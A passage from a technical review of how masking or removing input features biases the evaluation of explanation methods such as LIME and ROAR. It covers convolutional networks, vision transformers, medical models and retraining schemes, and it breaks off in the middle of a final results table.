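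Balasubramanian and Feizi split the change that masking makes to an image into three parts: the missing content, the mask's colour and the mask's shape. Colour alone can favour particular classes. When they blacked out the object, their network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse, and a bee-eater, a colourful bird, for a kite or a vulture. Grey did somewhat less harm than black but left most of the problem in place. With random square patches, it raised average accuracy from 0.18 to 0.24, still well below the 0.37 for removing the most salient patches first.

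ImageNet photographs have one label each, so to test pictures of several objects, Jain and colleagues used MS-COCO, which labels 80 kinds of object. They removed the people from the 21,634 validation images that contain them, blanking the area inside each "person" box except where it overlapped another object's box, so a dog in someone's arms would stay visible. They then compared the other objects that each model detected before and after the removal, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of objects in both lists divided by the number in either. If a model first detects a dog, a frisbee and a bench, and afterwards a dog, a bench and a television, the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5.

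ViT-S with dropped tokens kept its other predictions more consistently than ResNet-50 with black pixels. This is a realistic case, since someone debugging a model may want to know whether it relies on the people in a picture. But the result is weaker evidence of bias than the "maze" predictions. A person in mid-swing is real evidence for a tennis racket, so even an ideal model might change its racket prediction when the player disappears. ResNet-50 may simply have relied on people more than ViT-S did.

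### Brain scans, text and tables

Sridhar and colleagues found the bias in a vision transformer too. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16, which is larger than ViT-S, to recognise brain tumours in MRI scans. In one example, the model correctly predicts a tumour from the full scan and from a masked scan that keeps part of the relevant area. But when they black out irrelevant patches and leave the tumour visible, the model predicts "healthy".

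Across the dataset, the model's predictions were balanced on clean scans but skewed towards "healthy" on masked ones. Some of this skew would be correct, because "healthy" is a reasonable answer if the black patches cover the tumour. So the researchers also tried leaving the central patches unmasked, since tumours are most likely to be there, and the skew persisted.

They then measured the KL divergence on eight medical datasets. The models were ViT-B/16 for images, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for multiple-choice questions, and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, for tables. As replacement values they used black patches, a meaningless placeholder word and the average value of the column. They also tried each model's own way of leaving features out. For the transformers, this was attention masking, which stops the model from using the token of a removed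 patch or word and so has the same effect as dropping it. XGBoost accepts tables with gaps. Sridhar and colleagues report these values:

| Dataset | Model | Replacement value | Features left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | ViT-B/16 | 0.118 | 0.140 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | ViT-B/16 | 0.170 | 0.150 |
| Breast tissue slides (BreakHis) | ViT-B/16 | 0.187 | 0.154 |
| Exam questions (MedQA) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.161 | 0.027 |
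| Exam questions (MedMCQA) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.189 | 0.140 |
| Patient records (PhysioNet) | XGBoost | 0.117 | 0.081 |
| Breast cancer measurements | XGBoost | 0.102 | 0.213 |
| Fetal heart monitoring (CTG) | XGBoost | 0.106 | 0.285 |

Suppose a model predicts each of the four classes in the brain MRI dataset (three kinds of tumour and no tumour) equally often on clean scans. A divergence of 0.118 would then mean that the share of "no tumour" predictions had risen from 25 to about 48 percent, while the shares of the other three classes had fallen equally.

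The skew therefore also affects models other than convolutional networks and data other than images. Built-in support for missing features does not reliably remove it. On the breast cancer measurements and the heart monitoring data, leaving values out more than doubled the divergence. This may be because a model trained on nearly complete tables has few examples from which to learn how to handle missing values.

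The same experiments help separate class skew from miscalibration. Temperature scaling left the divergence almost unchanged on seven of the eight datasets, as expected, because it never changes the top class. The exception was MedMCQA, where the submitted version of the paper lists a jump from 0.189 to 0.781. Dividing logits by a positive number can't cause that jump, so the figure probably reflects an error or some other difference in the procedure.

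### How far transformers escape the bias

The newer results don't contradict Jain and colleagues' main finding that, on ImageNet, a ViT-S with dropped tokens is much less biased than convolutional networks with filled patches. But they do show that we can't assume from this finding that masking is safe for transformers in general.

The method of removal explains part of the difference between ViT-S and ResNet-50. When Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for ViT-S too, the bias was worse than with dropped tokens but still much milder than in ResNet-50. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that training with augmentations that include grey patches helped a ResNet-50 cope far better with masking, and that such augmentations also make vision transformers more robust. Neither of Jain and colleagues' models had this training, so it can't explain the gap between them. But when another transformer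 handles masks well, the reason may be its training more than its design.

Token removal also has limits. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) reports tests of a vision transformer on everyday photographs, pets and X-rays of bones and joints. The researchers removed random patches and measured how far the model's probabilities moved from those for the full image. With less than a quarter of the patches missing, most removal methods worked well. Beyond that, the predictions drifted even with attention masking, unless the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on partial images. The fine-tuned model saw the same remaining patches and drifted less, so lost evidence can't explain all of the drift. But this measure compares probabilities image by image and doesn't show whether the predictions leaned towards particular classes.

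Sridhar and colleagues' table shows class skew more directly. Attention masking lowered the divergence by 12 percent on chest X-rays and 18 percent on tissue slides, but raised it by 19 percent on brain scans. These results are poor for a method that Jain and colleagues describe as side-stepping the bias. The results may overstate the problem, because the divergence includes correct changes. A model that no longer has the tumour's tokens should answer "no tumour" more often. The checks that kept the tumour, or the centre of the scan, in view used black patches, so there is good evidence that black patches bias this transformer, but less certain evidence that removing tokens does.

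It is also unclear why ImageNet and the medical datasets give such different results. Medical scans resemble one another more than ImageNet photographs do, and a diagnosis such as "healthy" is a natural default when little is visible, whereas ImageNet has no class for an empty image. Sridhar and colleagues say nobody yet knows how the bias depends on the variety of the data and the design of the model.

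*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports a particularly severe effect of black patches in a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. Patches were removed step by step, and the model's confidence was averaged over all steps and the three classes. If the model gave the same three probabilities for every scan, this average would be one third, because the probabilities add up to one. The average was 0.355 when patches were blacked out in random order, which suggests that the output hardly depended on the scan once some of it was black. With attention masking, the average was 0.512.

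"Black" in this experiment was a value far below any in the scans. Filling patches with the darkest value in each scan instead gave 0.476, so the extreme fill value caused much of the distortion. It also made the comparison between explanations uninformative. With black patches, six explanation methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358 (lower is better), no real improvement on the 0.355 for random order. With attention masking, all six clearly beat random order, and the best two scored 0.336, compared with 0.512 for random order.

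## Why LIME explanations can score no better than random ones

Jain and colleagues ran the top-K ablation test on LIME explanations of ResNet-50 and ViT-S. For ViT-S, blacking out patches in the order ranked by the model's own explanation flipped its predictions clearly faster than blacking them out in random order. For ResNet-50, the explanation did no better than random. This may be because black patches flipped ResNet-50's predictions whichever parts of the image they covered. The explanations themselves may also have been poor, because LIME used black patches to compute them too.

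### Four rankings on two models

For each model, Jain and colleagues tested four rankings of the 196 patches:

- the model's own LIME explanation
- the LIME explanation of a model with the same architecture, trained from a different random seed
- the LIME explanation of the other architecture (ViT-S for ResNet-50, and ResNet-50 for ViT-S)
- a random ranking

If the test works, the model's own explanation should flip its predictions fastest. Two training runs of one architecture usually produce similar but not identical models, so the explanation from the model trained with the other seed should come next. The other architecture's explanation should do worse, and the random ranking should come last.

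On ViT-S, the model's own explanation flipped predictions fastest, followed by the one from the other seed, while ResNet-50's explanation and the random ranking flipped very few. On ResNet-50, all four rankings flipped predictions at roughly the same rate. Jain and colleagues conclude that the bias during evaluation changed ResNet-50's predictions more than the importance of the removed patches did.

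However, ResNet-50 and ViT-S differed in more than architecture in this experiment. Both LIME and the test blacked out patches for ResNet-50 but dropped tokens for ViT-S. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out, its own explanation beat the other three, so the convolutional design alone doesn't cause the tie.

### Superpixels and learned masks

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with superpixels. The explanations were again harder to tell apart on ResNet-50 than on ViT-S, and even random superpixels flipped ResNet-50's predictions quickly. Random superpixels also affected ViT-S more than random patches had. Jain and colleagues suggest this is because the superpixels were larger on average. ViT-S also lost every token that a removed superpixel touched, so it lost somewhat more of the image than ResNet-50.

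They also tried an explanation method by Fong and Vedaldi that learns a mask for each image. Every patch gets a weight w between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the patch intact, 0 makes it black, and values in between darken it. An optimiser then adjusts the 196 weights to minimise

class score of the darkened image + 0.01 · Σ(1 − w) + 0.2 · (differences between neighbouring weights)

The first term rewards masks that lower the class score, the second keeps the darkened area small, and the third keeps the mask smooth. The patches that end up darkest count as the most important.

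On ResNet-50, the learned masks, LIME and a random ranking had indistinguishable scores in the top-K ablation test. Jain and colleagues couldn't learn masks for ViT-S with token dropping, because the optimiser has to change the mask weights gradually and a token can only be kept or dropped.

The tie is surprising because the optimiser looks for the patches whose darkening lowers the class score most, and the test blackens those same patches. The smoothness term may partly explain the tie, since it favours compact masks, which seem to disturb ResNet-50 less than scattered ones. The optimiser may also settle on partly darkened patches, whereas the test turns them fully black. Whatever the cause, the problem isn't limited to LIME's regression.

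### How far masking can dilute the gap

Removing features to test a finished explanation introduces evaluation-time bias, which can make a good explanation score little better than a random ranking. In the earlier formula, the retained fraction is (1 − m)(1 − e), where m is the share of predictions flipped by masking alone and e is the share flipped by the loss of evidence. With the example values from before, raising m from 0 to 0.9 shrinks the good explanation's lead over the random ranking from 0.4 to 0.04.

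Even so, a gap of 0.04 would be easy to detect with 10,000 images, as many as Jain and colleagues used. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.0036, so the gap would be about 11 standard errors. The gap would shrink to 0.01 only if masking alone flipped 97.5 percent of the predictions.

The formula assumes that the two causes of flips are independent. This is probably wrong, since a photograph whose top class has only a narrow lead is vulnerable to both. In the extreme case, the photographs most vulnerable to one cause are also the most vulnerable to the other, and the retained fraction is one minus the larger of m and e. If m is 0.9, this fraction is 0.1 for both rankings, and the gap disappears. Dilution can therefore make the curves coincide if the overlap is strong enough, but only at values of K where masking alone flips most predictions.

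At small K, dilution doesn't seem to explain the whole tie between LIME and random rankings. Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out random patches of ResNet-50's input images until nothing was left. Averaged over the whole process, 19.3 percent of predictions were unchanged, so a prediction survived the loss of about 38 of the 196 patches on average. A good explanation should score better than a random ranking before that many patches are removed. However, their ResNet-50 may differ from the one that Jain and colleagues trained.

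Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, studied this problem on 100 ImageNet photographs with 40 versions of the test, combining five replacement methods, four numbers of regions (from 25 to 5,000) and two differently trained ResNet-50s. They tracked the probability of the original class rather than flips. If random removal leaves an average probability of 0.2, no explanation can beat it by more than 0.2, because a probability can't fall below zero. The lower the random curve was, the closer together the explanation methods' curves tended to be (a correlation of 0.88 between the height of the random curve and the spread of the others).

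In the versions with the lowest random curves, random order consistently outranked established explanation methods. Dilution can't explain this, because if masking does equal harm under both rankings, it can shrink an explanation's lead but can't put it behind random order. Either the explanations pointed to the wrong regions, or the random masks did more harm for some other reason.

### Bias in the explanation itself

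Explanation-time bias arises while LIME computes an explanation. LIME creates variants of the image by blacking out patches at random, typically about 98 of the 196. With that many black patches, ResNet-50 often predicts "maze" or "crossword puzzle". LIME is therefore measuring how much a patch adds to the "Labrador" score when about half the image is already black. The patch may add very little in that case, even if it is crucial in the intact photograph.

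Random error in LIME's weights can hide small effects. As an invented example, suppose the "Labrador" logit varies between variants with a standard deviation of 2. With 1,000 variants, each LIME weight then has a random error of about 2 · 2/√1000 = 0.13. If most patches add nothing, a patch that adds 0.5 will almost always rank in the top 20. If the black surroundings reduce its effect to 0.05, it will rank there only about 19 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a patch that adds nothing. LIME could therefore produce a nearly random ranking even for a model that relies heavily on a few patches.

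Jain and colleagues tested explanation-time bias more directly by changing the colour that LIME used. They set red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum, which gives eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. They computed an explanation with each colour for 10,000 images, then used Jaccard similarity to measure how well the top K patches agreed between each of the 28 pairs of colours.

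Random rankings also agree to some extent. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches on average, so their similarity is about 0.05. The similarity rises to about 0.33 for lists of 98 patches and to 1 for all 196. ResNet-50's explanations agreed only slightly more than random rankings did. If the explanations had mainly reflected how the model processed the intact photograph, the colour should have mattered much less.

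This disagreement is good evidence that something was wrong with the explanations before anyone tested them by removal. It doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from colour, because LIME's estimates are noisy even when the colour stays the same. Running LIME twice with the same colour and different random variants would show how much disagreement the noise causes. The eight colours are also extreme, so explanations made with grey and the mean colour might agree more.

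The explanations for ViT-S agreed perfectly, but only because token dropping uses no colour. Perfect agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness, since a method that always ranked the patches from left to right would also produce perfect agreement.

### Changing only the explanation

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared three versions of LIME on ResNet-50 while keeping the test the same. The versions used black patches, grey patches, or layer masking, which hides the removed area inside each layer of the network instead of painting over it. For every version, the test replaced the top 20 of about 200 regions with grey and measured how often the model still gave the correct label. They used 512 photographs and three ways of dividing them (Quickshift and SLIC are algorithms that produce superpixels). Lower accuracy is better:

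| Masking used by LIME | Square patches | Quickshift | SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.701 | 0.570 | 0.740 |
| Grey | 0.609 | 0.348 | 0.574 |
| Layer masking | 0.334 | 0.229 | 0.406 |

The model, photographs and test were the same within each column, so the differences must come from how LIME masked the images. Grey masking may have done better than black partly because the test also used grey. That can't explain why layer masking did better than grey, since grey matched the test more closely.

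The table also shows that a test with filled patches can separate explanations of ResNet-50. With square patches, accuracy was 0.701 for one explanation and 0.334 for another. The two figures would have been close if evaluation-time bias had determined the results at this K. The gap makes it more likely that poor explanations contributed to the tie that Jain and colleagues found, although their test used black, which disturbs ResNet-50 somewhat more than grey.

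The table has no random ranking, so it doesn't show whether LIME with black patches did better than chance. Balasubramanian and Feizi also compared LIME's scores with the outline of the labelled object, using a measure that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random scores. With square patches, LIME scored 0.020 with black, 0.078 with grey and 0.250 with layer masking. Agreement with the outline measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a model may rely on the background. Still, 0.020 is about what we would expect if LIME's ranking with black patches were mostly noise.

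### Crossing explanations with tests

To separate the two kinds of bias fully, a researcher could compute two explanations of the same model, one with strongly biased masking and one with less biased masking, and then score both explanations on two tests, one with each kind of masking. Each test would need its own random control.

| | Biased test | Less biased test |
|---|---|---|
| **LIME with biased masking** | A tie with random could come from either kind of bias | A lead over random would mean that the explanation was informative and the biased test had hidden it |
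| **LIME with less biased masking** | A lead over random would mean that the biased test can still identify a good explanation | The explanation should beat random, or something other than masking is wrong |

If explanation-time bias alone caused the tie, changing LIME's masking would restore its lead over random explanations in both tests. If evaluation-time bias alone caused it, changing the test would restore the lead for both versions of LIME. If either bias were enough on its own to cause a tie, LIME would clearly lead only in the bottom right cell, where both the masking and the test are changed.

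The experiment with four rankings covers the top left cell with ResNet-50 and the bottom right cell with ViT-S. It approximates the other two cells by testing each architecture's explanation on the other architecture, but this changes the model as well as the masking. For example, ResNet-50's explanation did about as badly as a random one on ViT-S. This is modest evidence that the explanation itself was poor. A good one might be expected to transfer at least partly, since both models recognise the same objects and an explanation from another ViT-S transferred well. The result could also be due to the two models relying on different patches.

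Blücher and colleagues crossed replacement methods on a single ResNet-50, but they used Shapley values instead of LIME. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that region is added to every possible set of the other regions. They divided each image into 25 superpixels and removed them in two orders, least important first and most important first. In this test, they replaced the removed superpixels with values calculated from the surrounding pixels. They scored each explanation by the area between the two removal curves, which is zero on average for a random ranking.

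Explanations that used the same fill as the test scored 0.47. Those that used the mean colour, the worst mismatch, still scored 0.40, compared with 0.35 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which doesn't remove regions. Explanations based on removal can therefore clearly beat random on a ResNet-50, even when the explanation and the test use different fills. The conditions were easier than in the LIME experiment, since the explanations had only 25 regions to score and the test used a more natural fill. Testing every pairing of fills with 196 square patches could give a different result.

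### Scattered and compact masks

Scattered masked patches disturb ResNet-50 more than a compact block does. Besides resembling a maze, they create more artificial edges, which may also contribute. A four-by-five block of 20 patches has a perimeter of 18 patch sides, while 20 patches that don't touch have a total perimeter of 80. Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest that abrupt changes at a mask's border activate filters that respond to edges.

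This could produce a tie even if the explanation is good. Suppose the explanation's patches form a block, and removing it flips 20 percent of predictions because of the block's shape and 50 percent because evidence is lost. The fraction of predictions retained is 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4. A random ranking that flips only 10 percent through lost evidence would also score about 0.4 if the shape of its scattered patches flipped 56 percent. The two effects are unlikely to balance so exactly at every K, but they could bring the curves much closer together.

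Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, tested the effect of scatter using VGG-16, an older convolutional network. They replaced individual pixels in ImageNet photographs with zeros or random noise. Masking random pixels lowered the class score faster than masking the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest, especially at the beginning. Grad-CAM produces smooth maps, so its top pixels form compact areas. Methods whose top pixels were isolated, such as plain gradients, did better in the test than methods whose top pixels were adjacent.

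They then combined Grad-CAM with random selection by masking random pixels from among the N that Grad-CAM ranked highest, with N between 15,000 and 30,000 out of about 50,000. This lowered the model's performance faster than masking pixels in Grad-CAM's own order or masking random pixels from the whole image. The advantage over Grad-CAM's order was greatest when about half of the N pixels were masked. It then shrank, reaching zero when all N were masked, because both methods had by then masked the same pixels.

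The combined masks did more harm than random pixels from the whole image, so the location of the pixels mattered. They also did more harm than masks that followed Grad-CAM's order, even though they included pixels that Grad-CAM ranked lower, probably because their pixels were more scattered. But scattered pixels also damage a larger part of the object than a compact block of the same size, so they may remove more evidence as well as create more edges. Wang and Wang acknowledge that they couldn't vary the masked area, the number of pixels and how isolated the pixels were independently.

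An ordinary random control is therefore not quite fair to an explanation that selects compact regions. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, use a control with more realistic shapes. They take the mask from an explanation of a different photograph and shift it by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction. The mask keeps a typical shape but has little to do with the new photograph. They shift it because objects in ImageNet tend to be near the centre, so an unshifted mask would often cover the object by chance.

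They use these borrowed masks to estimate how much of the loss in accuracy comes from the masking itself. Let F be the loss when the most important pixels go first and U the loss when the least important go first, both measured as the area above the accuracy curve. Let F′ and U′ be the same losses with borrowed masks. Then

loss caused by masking itself ≤ U + (F′ − U′)

Borrowed masks should remove equally little relevant information in either order, so F′ − U′ measures how much more harm the shapes of the top-ranked masks do than those of the bottom-ranked masks. The harm from the bottom-ranked shapes is at most U, the whole loss from those masks. With invented values of F = 0.15, U = 0.03, F′ = 0.09 and U′ = 0.07, masking itself accounts for at most 0.03 + (0.09 − 0.07) = 0.05 of F, so lost information accounts for at least 0.10.

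This method only works if a mask of a given shape does the same harm, on average, to any photograph, which seems plausible but isn't certain. Brocki and Chung applied it to four gradient-based explanations of ResNet-50, replacing pixels with heavily blurred ones. All four beat a random ranking even after allowing for the estimated effect of masking, so a tie with random isn't inevitable on ResNet-50. Both kinds of bias were probably weaker than in the LIME experiment, because blurring causes less bias than black patches and gradient-based methods don't compute explanations from hundreds of half-masked variants.

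### What a tie with random allows one to infer

An explanation that scores no better than a random one isn't necessarily worthless. Bias from missing inputs during evaluation may have hidden its advantage, or the random ranking may have scored well because the inputs it removed were scattered. Wang and Wang give another reason, which applies even to a linear model with no missingness bias. An attribution usually explains one class's score, but whether ablation changes the prediction depends on how far that score exceeds the other classes' scores.

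Suppose a model adds up these contributions:

| Region | Labrador | Golden retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 5 | 5 |
| Coat | 2 | 0 |
| Everything else | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **10** | **9** |

An explanation of the "Labrador" score correctly ranks the head above the coat. But removing the head leaves "Labrador" ahead by 5 to 4, while removing the coat puts "golden retriever" ahead by 9 to 8. Removing one of the two regions at random therefore flips the prediction half the time, whereas removing the head first, as the correct explanation ranks it, doesn't flip the prediction until both are gone. This can't be the main reason for the tie on ResNet-50, though, because LIME also explained a single class score on ViT-S and did well there.

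An explanation can be faulty even when the test is biased. ResNet-50's LIME explanations changed almost completely with the replacement colour, so the test was not the only problem. Anyone relying on such an explanation needs separate evidence for it, such as its scoring better than random explanations in a less biased test.

The random control was essential here. Without it, the speed with which ResNet-50's own explanation flipped predictions would have counted in its favour.

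### Later tests on other models

Later studies have mostly examined related questions instead of repeating the comparison of four rankings. Sridhar and colleagues cite the tie, but they use sufficiency to compare LIME explanations on brain scans before and after a correction to the model's outputs.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports a similar pattern with another test. The test crops an image to the smallest rectangle that contains an explanation's top pixels and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It couldn't clearly separate random pixels from real explanations on any of the models except a vision transformer. The smallest rectangle around thousands of randomly chosen pixels is nearly the whole image, so the prediction will usually stay the same and the random ranking will get a good score. Missingness bias may not be the reason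 for this result, because cropping doesn't fill anything in.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana et al., 2026) compares 13 explanation methods, including LIME, on one convolutional network and seven transformers. One of its measures, faithfulness correlation, removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the class score falls most for the sets with the highest total attribution. This measure barely distinguished the methods. That is a reason not to assume that a removal test will work well on a transformer, but faithfulness correlation differs too much from top-K ablation to confirm or contradict the result on ViT-S.

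The tie between LIME and random rankings may also depend on how a convolutional network was trained. Jain and colleagues altered their ResNet-50's training images only with random crops and flips. Blücher and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained using a newer recipe that alters the images much more heavily. When they filled regions with the mean colour, the standard network's confidence fell steeply, while the newer one still confidently predicted the correct class with much of the image covered. A random ranking would flip far fewer of the newer network's predictions, which leaves more room for a good explanation to score higher.

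## Retraining on masked inputs, and which model is then tested

Training on heavily altered images may make a network less sensitive to covered regions. An evaluator can go further and train it on the masked images themselves, so that the replacement value appears in the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test based on this idea, called ROAR ("remove and retrain").

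### Remove and retrain

ROAR scores an explanation method in five steps.

1. Train a network on ordinary photographs and compute an explanation for every image, in the training set as well as the test set.
2. Choose a share of pixels, such as 90 percent, and replace the highest-ranked pixels of every image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
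4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat for other shares, and for a random ranking as the control.

Lower accuracy is better, because it suggests that the removed pixels held information the new network couldn't get from the remaining ones. Accuracy is measured against the correct label, not the original model's prediction.

Hooker and colleagues argue that a mean-coloured pixel is uninformative only to a model that has learned to treat it that way. ResNet-50 classified 76.68 percent of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. In their random control, which replaced 90 percent of the pixels at random, its accuracy was 0.5 percent without retraining and 63.53 percent with it. A random tenth of the pixels is therefore enough to classify most of the photographs, so lost information can't explain the drop to 0.5 percent. The gap between the retrained and original networks doesn't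 measure missingness bias alone, though, because the retrained network may also have learned to use scattered pixels in ways the original never did.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs, which took 540 altered datasets with five training runs on each, or 2,700 runs in all. Sarpong and Commey still count ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness, but note that the computation it requires has mostly confined it to small experiments.

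### Sixteen artificial features

Hooker and colleagues first tried the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. Each example has the form

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with the label depending on whether z > 0

Here z is a random number that decides the label, η is random noise that affects all 16 features, and ε is a small amount of separate noise for each feature. The vectors a and d are fixed weights, and a is zero for the last 12 features. The researchers fitted a linear model and removed features in the correct order, in random order and in the worst order, which starts with the 12 uninformative features.

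Without retraining, removing features in the worst order lowered accuracy fairly quickly, so that order looked like a decent explanation. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 uninformative features had been removed, then fell as the informative ones were removed.

A smaller invented example shows why. It has three features, with the values 0.2z + η, 0.1z + η and η, and a model that subtracts the third from the first to get 0.2z, which always has the right sign. Setting the third feature to zero leaves 0.2z + η, which has the right sign only about 56 percent of the time. A retrained model can instead subtract the second feature from the first to get 0.1z, which always has the right sign.

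So ROAR detects whether information about the label remains in the data, but the worst order may not have been wrong about the original model. In the small example, the third feature carries no information about the label by itself, yet the model needs it to cancel the disturbance. A faithful explanation should therefore give that feature a high score, and ROAR would penalize the explanation for doing so.

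### Worse than random

The main experiments covered ImageNet, the bird collection Birdsnap and the dish collection Food 101. This table gives the accuracy in percent after retraining with 90 percent of the pixels removed:

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
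| Gradients | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradients) | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad (gradients) | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The edge filter marks sharp changes in brightness and does not use the model. Guided backpropagation is a version of gradients that discards negative values as they pass back through the network. Guided backpropagation, plain gradients and integrated gradients all did worse than random, and usually did so when smaller shares of pixels were removed too. The exception was guided backpropagation with 10 percent of pixels removed, which beat random by 0.4 to 1.6 points.

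SmoothGrad-Squared makes 15 noisy copies of the photograph, computes an explanation for each, squares the scores and averages them. VarGrad takes the variance of the scores instead. The two are nearly the same when a pixel's average score is close to zero, since the mean of the squares is the variance plus the square of the mean. Both did far better than random. Squaring a single explanation computed without added noise did only slightly better than random, and averaging noisy explanations without squaring mostly did worse.

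Evaluation-time bias doesn't explain these poor results. It can hide a good explanation by flipping most predictions under any ranking, as it may have done for LIME on ResNet-50. In ROAR, however, accuracy on ImageNet is still 63.53 percent with the random control and only 10.41 percent with VarGrad, so the test can detect a large difference. The networks had also trained on mean-coloured pixels, so unfamiliar fill can't explain the results either. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation had seemed to work when Hooker and colleagues tested them without retraining.

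The simplest interpretation is that these methods ranked pixels worse than chance. But a network retrained on the masked inputs can also score well because it learns to use other evidence in place of what was removed, or because the removal itself adds information about the correct label.

### Redundant and negatively scored pixels

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may stay high for either of two reasons: the original model did not use the removed pixels, or other pixels contain the same information. They test removing several different shares of the pixels because accuracy should fall sharply once the last copy of the information is removed. This works on artificial data with a few duplicated features. In photographs, the last copy may remain until almost all the pixels are removed, since a random tenth of them is enough for 63.53 percent accuracy.

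Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) describe a second problem in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. Removing the highest-scored pixels first leaves negatively scored pixels in place, and these can become better clues than they were before. Suppose grass appears in 50 of 100 photographs of Labradors and 70 of 100 photographs of sheep. Grass counts towards "sheep" and against "Labrador", so removal by score deletes it from the sheep photographs and leaves it in the Labrador photographs. A guess based only on grass would be right 60 percent of the time before removal and 75 percent of the time afterwards, because grass would then appear only with Labradors.

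The same thing happens with handwritten digits. In a picture of a 9, the pixels that count against "9" can trace out a 4, and a new network can learn that this leftover shape means 9. When Cai and colleagues removed the 90 percent of pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients, retrained accuracy was 97.0 percent, compared with 78.6 percent for random removal. This is a terrible score in ROAR, where a good ranking should lower accuracy more than random removal does.

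They propose ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores, or keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest. In the second test, higher accuracy indicates a better ranking. When they kept the top tenth of pixels, integrated gradients gave 99.0 percent accuracy on the digits. It also beat a random ranking on two collections of colour photographs, by 84 to 63 percent and 72 to 60 percent. The sign problem is also consistent with the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, whose scores can't be negative.

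Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping pixels, and considered it a poor way to tell methods apart. With the top tenth of ImageNet pixels kept, integrated gradients scored 70.38 percent and random selection 63.60, while VarGrad, the clear winner when pixels were removed, scored only 53.38. Negative scores can't explain VarGrad's poor result, because it has none. Its top pixels may cluster on part of an object, whereas random pixels give a coarse view of the whole picture.

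### Masks that reveal the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another source of clues, called mask leakage. The shape or position of the removed area can carry information about the class. Imagine a classifier that has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation highlights the object, and the evaluator covers it with grey. The new network never sees the object, but it can learn that grey on the left means "left". Its accuracy stays at 100 percent, so the explanation gets the worst possible score even though it is correct.

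To test how much masks reveal about an image's class, Rong and colleagues trained a network on maps of which pixels an explanation would remove, without the pixels themselves. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80 percent accuracy with masks from the most revealing explanation method, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full images.

They separate the sources of information with an identity from information theory:

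I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

C is the class, M the mask and x′ the image after filling. Each I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The left side limits how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right, which the evaluator wants to measure, is the information the remaining pixels add about the class once the mask is known. The second is the information the mask gives about the class. The third is the part of the mask's information about the class that can't be recovered from the filled image alone.

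In the left-or-right example, the uncovered background carries no information, so the first term is zero. The mask reveals the answer, so the second term is one bit. If the fill is plain grey, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and the total is one bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the fill blends in completely, the third term is also one bit and cancels the second, so the total is zero, as it should be once the object is gone.

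Mask leakage raises accuracy whether the evaluator removes the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked pixels. High accuracy counts against a method when the top pixels are removed, but in its favor when they are kept. A method whose masks leak information should therefore score badly on the first test and well on the second, as integrated gradients did in both sets of experiments.

### Filling pixels so that the mask is hard to see

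Rong and colleagues designed a fill that makes the mask hard to recover. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each direct neighbour by 1/6 and each diagonal one by 1/12. If some neighbours are missing too, their values are also unknown, so the method solves the equations for all missing pixels together.

Take two missing pixels side by side, A and B, on the border between a dark area with value 60 on the left and a brighter area with value 120 on the right. The equations are

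A = (60 + 60 + 60 + B)/6 + (60 + 60 + 120 + 120)/12 = 60 + B/6

B = (120 + 120 + 120 + A)/6 + (60 + 60 + 120 + 120)/12 = 90 + A/6

The solution is A ≈ 77 and B ≈ 103, a smooth step from dark to bright. The researchers then add a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to spot pixels that are exact averages of their neighbours. They call this method noisy linear imputation. A small network trained to find the filled pixels made almost no mistakes when the fill was a fixed colour, and many more when it was noisy linear imputation.

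Rong and colleagues then ranked eight explanation methods with different versions of the test and measured how well the rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation:

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Top pixels removed first and last, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
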